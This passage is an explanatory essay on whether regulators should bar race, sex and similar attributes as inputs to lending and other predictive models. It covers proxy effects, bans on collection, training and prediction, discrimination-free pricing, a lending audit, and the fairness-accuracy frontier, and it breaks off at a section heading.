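# Should regulators ban sensitive attributes as model inputs? What controlling inputs can achieve when a developer chooses the model

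## What an input ban is and how its effects are judged

An input ban forbids the developer of a predictive model from using some fact about people, such as their race or sex, as an input. Lending probably has the longest record of working under such rules. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in credit by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and lenders have relied on algorithms for most of the years since, as Black, Bogen and colleagues recount in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

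A lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan could use income, years in work, earlier debts and sex. The lender is the developer, the party that chooses the model. Sex is a protected attribute, a trait whose use in decisions the law restricts. The regulator does not write the model or control how the lender weighs the inputs, but it can ban the use of sex as an input. The lender then picks the model that serves it best using the remaining inputs, normally the one that loses the least money on bad loans and on good customers turned away.

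A regulator that built the model itself would have little reason to ban inputs, because it could ignore any input and so could never be worse off for having one more. This argument fails when someone else chooses the model, a situation that Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study in *Algorithm Design*. In one of their examples, a bank wants to profit from its loans, while a regulator wants the rate of wrongful refusals not to differ too much between groups, such as men and women. Any further input helps the bank pursue profit. It may also widen the gap in wrongful refusals, in which case the regulator does better if the bank doesn't have that input. But it may instead narrow the gap, because a more accurate model can be better for women too.

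### Unawareness and the two legal concepts

The idea behind most input bans is what computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, the view that a model is fair if protected attributes are not among its inputs. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define it formally in *Counterfactual Fairness*, credit it to earlier work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, and note that it was originally only a baseline.

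Criticism came before the formal definition. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the same idea "fairness through blindness" and described how to defeat it in an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils". They argued that deleting the sex and "interested in" fields from a man's social network profile almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because his male friends' stated preferences predict his own well.

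Two objections to input bans have since become standard. The first is that permitted inputs act as proxies for the protected attribute, so a model can still treat the groups differently. The second is that a ban removes useful information. Where the same record predicts different outcomes for men and for women, a model that doesn't use sex as an input misjudges at least one group.

Kusner and colleagues use a hypothetical car insurer to show how leaving out an attribute can create unfairness. The insurer cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anybody else. If the insurer prices on car colour alone, it will overcharge that race. Adding race to a linear model can separate the two reasons for owning a red car and remove the surcharge on the group. Real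 credit data show errors that fit this pattern, though they do not always disadvantage the group one might expect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used a US online lender's inputs to build their own model without race or sex. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers, so the omission seems to have disadvantaged women and favoured Black applicants.

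American law has two concepts of discrimination, and an input ban addresses only one of them directly. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens one group without sufficient justification. In a disparate-impact case over lending, as Coots and colleagues explain, the plaintiff must point to a practice that produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate aim, and the only aim courts have accepted is judging creditworthiness. So a difference in outcomes between men and women is not yet disparate impact in the legal sense. (The federal consumer finance bureau has recently dropped disparate impact from its lending regulation, though courts have consistently read the statute itself to cover it.)

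Removing sex from the model's inputs eliminates the most obvious form of disparate treatment. The model can still have a disparate impact, and anyone testing for this needs to know which applicants are women.

### Bans on collecting, on training and on predicting

A ban on using applicants' sex can mean any of three rules. A collection ban forbids the lender to record it. A training ban lets the lender keep the record but not use it to build the model. A prediction ban lets the lender use sex while building the model, but the finished model must score new applicants without it.

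Countries differ in which of these they impose. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* contrasts Singapore, where lenders may collect and use sex, with the United States, where they may not use it and may collect it only for mortgages. In Canada and the European Union, lenders may collect the attribute but may not use it as a feature in the models that decide on individual loans, either in training or in screening.

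A developer can use sex to prepare training data without making it a model input. Men make up about 80 percent of past borrowers worldwide, according to INSEAD Knowledge, so a model trained on the raw records learns mostly how men repay. To rebalance the data, the developer can give women's records more weight or drop some of the men's. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated this with public data from a fintech lender. In the simulation, rebalancing reduced discrimination but also lowered predictive quality and profit by varying amounts. A training ban allows rebalancing if it prohibits only the use of sex as a feature, but not if it prohibits any use of sex in development.

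American lenders mostly choose the broad reading themselves. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and found that many firms take the prohibition of disparate treatment to mean that protected attributes should play no part in model development at all. A popular arrangement is a firewall, in which one team builds the model and a separate team, the only one with the demographic data, tests it. One engineer said that after a bad test, the modellers are told to change the model but may not see the analysis that would show them how. Another institution gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator and caps the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information.

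A collection ban goes further, since a developer who never collects the attribute cannot measure the model's error rate for each group. In 2019 a woman was refused a higher credit line on the Apple Card, although her credit record was better than her husband's and his line was 20 times hers. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, answered that "we do not know your gender or marital status", and New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law. The bank's answer rules out explicit use of sex, but it also means the bank could not have checked from its own records whether the model made more mistakes about women. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual measures of fairness between groups need demographic data in both training and evaluation.

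Auditors partly get around this by estimating the attributes. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard method in US lending, estimates race from a person's surname and place of residence. Coots and colleagues estimated sex from first names. These estimates add errors, and Coots and colleagues warn that they may considerably understate racial disparities. Kelley and colleagues conclude that firms should be able to collect protected attributes, at the very least to measure discrimination. That is an argument against collection bans, but not necessarily against the other two.

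### Loss, group error and the equality gap

To judge what a ban does, one needs a measure of how well a model treats each group. Liang and colleagues start from a loss, a number ℓ(d, y) that records how bad decision d is for a person whose true type is y. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The error of group g is the average loss among its members:

e(g) = E[ ℓ(d, y) | G = g ]

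G is the group a person belongs to. Accuracy improves when the errors of both groups fall, and equality improves when the equality gap, |e(r) − e(b)|, shrinks.

Suppose 100 men (group r) and 100 women (group b) apply for loans, and the lender could use any of three models. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Men: wrongly refused + wrongly approved | Women: wrongly refused + wrongly approved | Group errors (r, b) | Equality gap | Average error |
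|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 6 | 20 + 10 | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 8 + 12 | 15 + 10 | (0.20, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 10 + 20 | 20 + 10 | (0.30, 0.30) | 0 | 0.30 |

An accuracy-minded developer minimises a weighted sum of the two groups' errors and gives no weight to the gap between them. With equal weights, that developer picks Model 1. An equality-seeking regulator, who minimises the gap first and total error second, picks Model 3. Model 3 has the same error for women as Model 1 and closes the gap only because its error for men is three times as high. A regulator who minimises the higher of the two errors picks Model 2, where that error is 0.25.

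Liang and colleagues do not say which of these preferences is right. They rule out a model only if another model beats it, meaning that the other does at least as well on both group errors and on the gap, and strictly better on at least one of them. No model in the table beats another in this sense. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of pairs of group errors that the inputs make possible and that no other possible pair beats.

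Whether Model 3's errors are equal for men and women depends on the choice of loss. If a bad loan counts three times as much as a good customer turned away, its errors become 0.70 for men and 0.50 for women. For an applicant who cares only about wrongful refusals, the model is worse for women, because it wrongly refuses 20 women and 10 men. A requirement that errors be equal is therefore incomplete until the regulator specifies which errors count and by how much.

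Equal error rates are also only one of several ideas of fairness. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty measures. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates in both groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. Calibration requires that predicted risk match the observed default rate within each group. Dwork and colleagues instead proposed a standard for individuals, under which similar people should receive similar decisions.

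These standards can conflict. Predictive parity requires that an approval (or a refusal) imply the same chance of repayment in both groups. Kusner and colleagues note that an imperfect model cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equality of opportunity if the two groups repay at different rates.

Another limitation of error-based measures is that they treat the recorded outcome as the truth to be predicted. Kusner and colleagues describe a prejudiced employer who rejects qualified applicants from one group, some of whom then default on loans because they have no job. A model that predicts every default has zero error for both groups, but it carries the employer's prejudice into lending. The record may also be misleading. In Kusner and colleagues' policing example, arrests are higher in neighbourhoods with more police, so a model could match the arrest data exactly without showing who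 breaks the law.

Liang and colleagues accept that their measure has a limit. Even perfect prediction of crime in both groups would not address the historical inequities that shaped the groups' different base rates, the rates at which the outcome occurs in each. An input ban does not repair the outcome data either, since it changes only what the developer knows about the people whose outcomes the model predicts.

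### Controlling what the developer learns

Economists study problems of this kind in a field called information design. One party controls what another learns, and the other then acts in its own interest. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use a courtroom example. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no evidence, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty, and would convict the guilty 30 percent if the evidence were complete.

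The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants. The prosecutor has told no lies, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and still makes the best decisions the available evidence allows.

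In the lending case, the regulator is in the prosecutor's position and the lender is in the judge's. The regulator cannot order the lender to care about the equality gap, but it can control the inputs so that the lender's pursuit of profit leads to a model the regulator prefers. It has less freedom than the prosecutor because it has to work with inputs that already exist.

Any processing of those inputs before the developer sees them is a garbling. With full disclosure there is none, and the developer receives every input unaltered, including the protected attribute. Liang and colleagues give three examples of garbling:

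- Deleting. The full record is (income, debts, sex) and the developer receives (income, debts). An input ban is a garbling of this kind. So are the "ban-the-box" rules that keep employers from using criminal history in hiring.
- Coarsening. The developer learns only the range in which a value falls, for example whether a score from 1 to 4 is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. In 1997 administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted to influence admissions at its law school, gave the admissions committee applicants' test scores in intervals instead of exact numbers.
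- Adding noise. The developer receives the true value plus a random amount, say one point up or one point down with equal probability. The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google add noise to people's data for the sake of privacy, so the technique is already in use at scale, though for a different purpose.

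## What happens to a model when the attribute is removed

A lender that may not use race or sex as an input still has to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. Let Y be 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays, let x stand for the permitted inputs, and let g be the borrower's group. A model that lacks g is blind. The best it can do for people with record x is to predict the share of them who default, which is an average over the groups:

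E[Y | x] = Σ_g P(g | x) · E[Y | x, g]

Among people with record x, P(g | x) is the proportion who belong to group g, and E[Y | x, g] is that group's default rate. An aware model, which has g as an input, can give each of these people their own group's rate. The blind model has to give them all the average of the groups' rates, weighted by P(g | x).

Both standard objections to input bans follow from this formula. First, the permitted inputs can act as proxies for the removed attribute. If the weights change with x, the blind score can change too, even where x makes no difference to default within any group. Second, if the groups' default rates differ, the blend lies between them, so the score is too high for one group and too low for another.

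An invented example shows the first effect. A city has 100 borrowers from group r, of whom 10% default, and 100 from group b, of whom 20% default. Address makes no difference to default within either group, but 80 members of group r live in the north and 20 in the south, while 20 members of group b live in the north and 80 in the south. The blind score in the north is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and in the south it is 18%. Southerners get worse scores only because they are more likely to belong to group b. The average score is 13.2% in group r and 16.8% in group b, so the ban cuts the difference between the groups from 10 points to 3.6. It would cut the difference less if address were a better proxy for group. If 95% of each group lived in its own half of the city, the difference would be 8.1 points.

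For the second effect, suppose that the permitted inputs reveal nothing about sex. Among borrowers with a certain record, 12 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women default, and half of these borrowers are women. The blind score is 10% for all of them, two points too high for the women and two points too low for the men. In general, the error for women is:

E[Y | x] − E[Y | x, woman] = P(man | x) · (E[Y | x, man] − E[Y | x, woman])

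Each group's error therefore grows with the other group's share of borrowers. If men made up 80 percent of these borrowers, the blind score would be 11.2%, which is 3.2 points too high for women but only 0.8 points too low for men. The errors cancel out across all borrowers, so a lender that compared total predicted defaults with total actual defaults would not detect them.

As proxies improve, P(g | x) approaches 0 or 1 and the blind score approaches the aware one, so the ban makes less difference, good or bad. Without proxies, the ban changes the scores most and the model misjudges each group most. Critics often say both that proxies defeat a ban and that a ban destroys useful information. Both can be partly true of the same model, but the more fully proxies defeat the ban, the less information it destroys.

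### How much the permitted inputs reveal

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes an extreme proxy. A bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they hold, each of which explains half of the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both facts lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

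Most real inputs are harder to classify. Zip codes are the textbook proxy for race in American lending, but they probably also carry information about default, for instance because house prices move differently in different places. Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy* that nobody has a full model of what causes default, so nobody can cleanly separate the part of an input that merely stands in for race from the part that carries information about repayment.

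It is easier to measure how much a set of inputs reveals about the attribute. Gillis did this with about 3,000 mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990, each with around 40 variables, mostly traditional ones such as debts, credit history and loan terms. With age removed, Gillis trained a model to predict from the other variables whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median. The model's AUC was 0.84, meaning that if it were given one older and one younger applicant, it would pick out the older one 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The AUC for marital status was 0.9. Lenders today often have far more data about each applicant, so these figures are probably low by current standards.

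It is hard to guess which inputs best predict a removed attribute. The mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black better than zip codes did, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.79 respectively. (The article's text attaches the higher figure to zip codes, apparently by mistake, since it also describes the curve for the mortgage variables as the higher one almost throughout.) *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits have found hiring models picking up an applicant's sex from schools and extracurricular activities.

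Banning the strongest proxies too can still fail, because inputs can reveal a group together even when none does so alone. Suppose that group b consists of homeowners without a car and tenants with one, that group r is everybody else, and that all four combinations are equally common. Neither home ownership nor car ownership is correlated with the group, but together they identify it exactly. A flexible machine-learning model can find such combinations, while a regulator who checks inputs one at a time will miss them.

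### Removing race, its proxies and most other inputs

Gillis also simulated what successive bans would do to a lender's risk scores, extending an exercise from *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019). A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, learned to predict default from data on 2,000 applicants and then scored 2,000 others. In the 2019 version, removing race left most of the difference in scores between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The 2022 version, which compared white applicants with all others, gave the same result. Part of the reduction had little to do with race, because a model with fewer inputs distinguishes less between any two people.

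These results are weaker evidence about proxies than they seem. The Boston data record which applications lenders approved but not who later repaid, so Gillis simulated defaults using a model that was fitted to the approval decisions and left out race. Race therefore has no effect of its own on the simulated defaults, and E[Y | x, g] is the same for every group at the same values of the other inputs, x. Aware and blind models should then give nearly the same scores, however well the other inputs reveal race. The remaining gap between the groups reflects their different debts, incomes and credit histories. The simulation does show that a large gap in scores can exist without the attribute or its closest correlates, which matters to a regulator who hopes that a ban will equalise outcomes.

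The strictest rule allows only inputs from an approved list. Gillis simulated this by keeping a few traditional inputs, such as income, the ratio of debt to income and features of the loan. The scores bunched around the average and became less accurate. People with little credit history could suffer most from such a rule, since a lender that can't use newer kinds of data may be unable to tell that they are likely to repay. Gillis cites a finding by the US consumer finance bureau that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16 percent lower.

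A statistical screen could replace the fixed list. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, by Bartlett and colleagues, proposes an "Input Accountability Test". As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder, and excludes the input if the remainder is correlated with the protected attribute. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit inputs would pass. The test needs data on the protected attribute, so a lender barred from collecting data on race could not run it for race.

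Better data can make a ban irrelevant in two ways. Race may help to predict default only because it stands in for something the lender cannot see, such as wealth. Once the lender has good data on wealth, people of different races with the same record default at the same rate, so even an aware model gains no accuracy from using race. Age may matter in its own right, because it affects a borrower's future income. More data will not make age irrelevant to default, but they will make it easier to infer, moving P(g | x) towards 0 or 1. In both cases the blind and aware models end up with the same scores, but only in the second does the blind model in effect use the attribute that the law meant to exclude.

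### Averaging the attribute out

There is a way to stop inputs from acting as proxies without removing them. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a model that excludes the contentious inputs altogether. The developer first estimates the model with the protected attribute included, so that each permitted input gets only the weight it deserves among people of the same group. To score a new applicant, the developer ignores the applicant's own group and averages the predictions over all groups, using the same weights for everyone:

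h(x) = Σ_g P(g) · E[Y | x, g]

This formula differs from the blind one only in using P(g), the group's share of the whole population, in place of P(g | x), its share among people with the same record. An applicant's address can no longer affect the score by serving as evidence of the applicant's group.

A variation on the divided city example shows what this preserves. Living in the south now raises the risk of default by four points in both groups.

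| Model | Score in the north | Score in the south | Average score, group r | Average score, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 10% (r), 20% (b) | 14% (r), 24% (b) | 10.8% | 23.2% |
| Blind | 12% | 22% | 14% | 20% |
| Attribute averaged out | 15% | 19% | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Blind, address also removed | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The blind model scores southerners ten points higher than northerners. Four of those points reflect the real effect of living in the south, and six arise because southerners are more likely to belong to group b. Averaging out keeps the four points and drops the six. Banning address as well drops all ten.

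Insurance mathematicians use the same correction, which they call discrimination-free pricing. Lindholm and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. A follow-up paper, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), contrasts the discrimination-free price with the "unawareness price", which is the blind prediction. The unawareness price avoids direct discrimination but can still discriminate by proxy. The discrimination-free price averages the full model's predictions over a fixed distribution of the attribute. Interpreting that average as removing the attribute's causal influence requires an assumption about what causes insurance claims.

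If the attribute's effect varies with the other inputs, averaging with the population shares as weights can produce premiums that add up to more or less than the total claims. An insurer can choose other weights to correct this.

Averaging out the attribute solves only the first of the blind model's two problems, and it can make the second worse. In the table, group r's average score is 5 points above its actual default rate when the attribute is averaged out, but only 3.2 points above in the blind model. Group b's average score is too low by the same amounts. The blind model's scores were closer to each group's true risk because it used the proxies. Whether a regulator should welcome averaging out depends on whether the aim is to stop people's scores from depending on their group or to make the scores accurate for each group.

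Both versions of the method need the attribute in training, because the developer cannot estimate E[Y | x, g] without knowing g. A prediction ban permits this use, since the finished model scores applicants without using their group. A training ban forbids it, and a collection ban leaves the developer without the data. Many American lenders use firewalls to keep demographic data away from the people who build the models, which has the same effect as a training ban.

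This leads some opponents of proxy discrimination to ask for more data on protected groups. The possible remedies in Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) include a duty to collect and disclose such data, and a requirement that firms use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. Insurance researchers have also looked for ways to limit the intrusion on privacy. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), as its title indicates, uses sensitive attributes altered to protect privacy.

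### When the same record means different things

A model without the sensitive attribute can rank the members of a group in the wrong order, as well as score the whole group slightly too high or too low. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) retell an example from Dwork and colleagues. In a minority group S, the most talented people go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population.

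Suppose a tenth of the applicants from each field belong to S. Among science applicants, 80 percent of those in S and 30 percent of the others are talented. Among finance applicants, the figures are 20 and 60 percent. A blind model estimates the chance of talent at 35 percent for science and 56 percent for finance. The employer therefore prefers applicants from finance, even within S, where those from science are more likely to be talented. An aware model would avoid this mistake, which would benefit both the employer and the talented members of S.

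Gillis simulated a less extreme case in lending. In the simulation, ability is equally common among white and minority borrowers and lowers the risk of default, but the lender sees only whether a borrower went to college. Because colleges discriminate against minority applicants, not having gone to college is weaker evidence of low ability for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. Without race as an input, the model treats it as equally strong evidence for both groups and overestimates minority borrowers' risk. Adding race brings the two groups' scores closer together.

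Real credit scores may have a similar flaw. Gillis and Spiess note a criticism that credit rating agencies focus on loans from mainstream banks and treat loans from finance companies less favourably. If minority borrowers rely more on finance companies, their credit scores are a weaker measure of how reliable they are. A model that included race as an input could give those scores less weight.

The ban hurts the minority in all three examples, but the formula does not imply that it always will. The effect depends on whether members of the minority default less or more often than other people with the same record, and finding that out requires repayment data.

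Early evidence on women came from the simulation by Kelley and colleagues. It compared lenders allowed to use applicants' gender in the model, lenders allowed to collect it but not use it in the model, and lenders not allowed to collect it. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022), a summary by one of the study's authors, concludes that collecting protected information may both reduce discrimination and raise profits. When most past borrowers in the lending data are men, a score that ignores gender will be close to the men's default rate, and women will bear most of any error.

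### Returns on 79,251 loans

The best real-world evidence comes from the audit by Coots and colleagues, which covered race as well as gender and used records of what borrowers repaid. Their main data were 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software alone decided whether to lend and at what rate. The auditors had all the risk variables the platform used, which outside researchers rarely get.

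They tested for discrimination by comparing profits, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, and competition pushes returns to the same level, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Higher returns on loans to one group suggest that its members paid too much for their risk. They measured profit by the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the sum lent. For example, a lender who lends $100 and gets back $109 a year later has earned 9 percent.

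Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Women defaulted less often than men (10.5 versus 11.8 percent of loans) but paid almost the same average interest rate (19.6 versus 19.7 percent). Black borrowers paid a higher average rate than White borrowers (20.2 versus 19.4 percent), but they also defaulted more often (13.4 versus 10.7 percent of loans), and the higher rate did not make up for the extra losses.

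Comparing default rates alone would not have been enough. Even if a lender estimated everyone's risk perfectly and approved everyone with a default risk below 10 percent, the approved members of one group might default more often because a larger share of them were close to the limit. Comparing returns largely avoids this problem because the interest rate should already reflect each borrower's risk.

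Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gaps. The first was that a cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer borrowers, but men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, and the platform had set higher target returns for them. The second was that men and Black borrowers might have been better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. To check this, the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and found that similar gaps remained.

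That left the risk model as the most likely cause. Coots and colleagues had to build their own blind model because the platform withheld its risk score. Their model clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers, slightly overestimated it for women, and was well calibrated for men and for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

The formula explains part of this. Black borrowers had taken out only about 10 percent of the loans, so the blend was close to the default rates of everyone else, and most of the error fell on Black borrowers. The formula explains the gender result less well, because there were nearly as many women as men and one would expect the men's scores to be off by a similar amount in the other direction. Some of the error missing from the men's scores may have fallen on the 17 percent of borrowers whose gender the platform could not infer, who defaulted more often than either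 men or women.

The platform's real model seems to have made the same mistakes. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. One would expect this if the platform set rates using a score that was too low for Black borrowers and too high for women.

It is unclear why Black borrowers defaulted more than others with the same record. Coots and colleagues suggest that people with the same finances on paper may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a crisis, but this is only one of many possibilities they consider.

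Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model corrected the predictions for every group but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667, which is within the margin of error. A lender that looked only at that figure would conclude that the ban did not hurt its model, and would miss that it was mispricing loans to women and to Black borrowers.

The blind model therefore disadvantaged women and favoured Black borrowers, relative to each group's risk, so lifting the ban would help women but not Black borrowers. Under the aware model, approval rates would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by half a point for men. They would fall by about 3 points for Black applicants and rise by about one point for the other racial groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. They would barely change for women, who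 would gain mainly from extra approvals.

The audit has limits. It tested how loans were priced, not whether they were refused, so a lender that turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random would pass. Race and gender were estimated from names and places of residence. The "aware" model used these estimates as inputs, so some of what it learned could be about neighbourhoods rather than race. The data also come from a single lender, though other studies have found similar results. Coots and colleagues cite work in which credit scores underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women with poor credit.

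A regulator could also allow gender as an input while continuing to ban race. This would correct the overestimate for women but leave most of the underestimate for Black borrowers in place. The two errors affect Black women in opposite directions. Within each racial group, loans to women earned more than loans to men, so lifting the ban on gender alone would probably help Black women too.

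## How the inputs determine which group errors are possible

The two models in the audit of the online lender, one with race and gender and one without, were built only to predict default as well as possible. A developer could build many other models from either set of inputs, including some that give up accuracy to make the groups' errors more equal. To judge a ban, a regulator needs to know which pairs of group errors are possible with the attribute and which are possible without it. Liang and colleagues work this out for any set of inputs. They find that accuracy and equality can conflict in two ways, and that a simple property of the inputs determines which conflict a regulator faces.

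### The errors that a model can reach

In Example A, an invented case, a hospital must decide which patients to treat. Thirty percent of its patients belong to group r and 70 percent to group b. The model's only input is a symptom, x, which half the patients in each group have. In group r, nobody without the symptom needs treatment, and 30 percent of those with it do. In group b, 30 percent of those without the symptom need treatment, and 70 percent of those with it do. A wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right decision has a loss of 0.

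The hospital can follow four fixed rules:

| Who gets treatment | Error of group r | Error of group b | Equality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Patients with the symptom | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Everybody | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Patients without the symptom | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the rule makes no mistakes about group r patients without the symptom, but 70 percent of those with it get treatment they don't need. The error for group r is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. In group b, the rule is wrong about 30 percent of patients with the symptom and 30 percent of those without it, so the error is 0.30.

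The hospital can also mix rules by choosing one at random for each patient. If it tosses a coin to choose between the first two rules, each group's error is the average of its errors under the two, which gives (0.25, 0.40). On a graph with group r's error on the horizontal axis and group b's on the vertical axis, the four rules are the corners of a parallelogram and the mixtures fill it in. This parallelogram is the feasible set, which contains every pair of group errors that some model can produce from the given inputs. Richer inputs give a feasible set with more corners. The set never has holes or dents, because any two models can be mixed and the mixtures lie on the straight line between them.

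Three points in the feasible set matter most. Group r's best point is the pair with the lowest error for group r. In Example A this is (0.15, 0.50), where the hospital treats nobody. Group b's best point is (0.35, 0.30), where the hospital treats the patients with the symptom. The most equal point is the pair with the smallest gap between the two groups' errors or, if several pairs tie, the one with the lowest errors. Here it is (0.325, 0.325), which the hospital reaches by treating seven out of eight patients with the symptom, chosen at random, and nobody else.

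### A rule that very different regulators accept

The test for whether one model beats another, described earlier, is Liang and colleagues' dominance rule. In symbols, a pair e′ dominates a pair e if

e′(r) ≤ e(r), e′(b) ≤ e(b) and |e′(r) − e′(b)| ≤ |e(r) − e(b)|,

with at least one of the three strictly smaller. In Example A, treating nobody dominates treating everybody. Group b's error and the gap are the same under both rules, but group r's error is 0.15 instead of 0.85. The undominated pairs in the feasible set make up the fairness-accuracy frontier.

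Regulators with different aims can accept this rule. A dominating pair always has a strictly lower error for at least one group, because two pairs with the same errors also have the same gap. A utilitarian regulator, who minimises the average error over the whole population, therefore prefers the dominating pair. An equality-seeking regulator also prefers it, because it has either a smaller gap, or the same gap and a lower total error.

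A Rawlsian regulator, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the higher of the two errors. This regulator also prefers a dominating pair, because such a pair must lower the worse-off group's error. If that error stayed the same, the better-off group's error could not fall without widening the gap.

These regulators can still choose different points on the frontier. In Example A, the utilitarian picks (0.35, 0.30) because group b is larger. The Rawlsian and the equality-seeking regulator both pick (0.325, 0.325). The rule does exclude some preferences, such as wanting a particular group to have more errors.

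Liang and colleagues also show that a simple formula can generate the whole frontier. Let a regulator minimise

γ(r) · e(r) + γ(b) · e(b) + γ(f) · |e(r) − e(b)|,

where the weights on the two errors are positive and the weight on the gap is zero or more. Varying the weights produces every pair on the frontier and no others. The utilitarian's weight on the gap is zero. The Rawlsian gives all three terms the same weight, because the two errors plus the gap add up to twice the higher error. For every pair on the frontier, there is also some regulator who accepts the dominance rule and likes that pair best. Nobody can rule out more pairs without taking a side on how much equality matters.

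### Balanced and skewed inputs

The inputs in Example A are group-balanced, meaning that each group has a lower error than the other under the model that is best for that group. Under the best model for group r, the error is 0.15 for group r and 0.50 for group b. Under the best model for group b, the error is 0.30 for group b and 0.35 for group r.

Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both best points. If that group is r, the inputs are r-skewed. A tie at the other group's best point still counts as skew, but ties at both points count as balance.

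Example B is an extreme case. The two groups are equally large, and half of each group needs treatment. The only input is a test that is always right for group r but only 60 percent accurate for group b. If the hospital follows the test, the errors are (0, 0.4). Neither group can have a lower error, so this is the best point for both. Group r has the lower error even under the model that is best for group b, so the inputs are r-skewed.

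A hospital that ignores the test and treats everybody or nobody gets (0.5, 0.5), the most equal point. One that does the opposite of what the test indicates gets (1, 0.6). The feasible set is the line through these three pairs.

By the main theorem, the frontier with balanced inputs is the ordinary Pareto frontier, the set of error pairs at which neither group's error can fall unless the other's rises. With skewed inputs, the frontier includes the Pareto frontier but may continue past it to the most equal point. Along this extra stretch, both groups' errors normally rise while the gap between them shrinks. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, restate the result as a test of whether the two frontiers coincide, which they do if and only if the groups' best points lie on opposite sides of the line where the errors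 are equal.

In Example A, the frontier is the line from (0.15, 0.50) to (0.35, 0.30), and any move along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's. In Example B, the Pareto frontier is the single pair (0, 0.4), and the full frontier runs from there to (0.5, 0.5). Along the full frontier, each increase of 10 percentage points in group r's error comes with an increase of 2 points in group b's, so the gap between them narrows by 8 points.

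Each step adds 12 points of error in total and removes 8 points of gap. A regulator who gives the two groups' errors equal weight would therefore accept the exchange only if the gap has more than one and a half times the weight of either error. The utilitarian and the Rawlsian both stay at (0, 0.4). The equality-seeking regulator goes all the way to (0.5, 0.5), where the hospital discards a useful test.

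Some people do make choices like this. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which subjects choose between ways of dividing payoffs. Only a minority prefer a more equal division that leaves people worse off, but in one 2007 experiment that minority was 31 percent of subjects.

### Why skew lengthens the frontier

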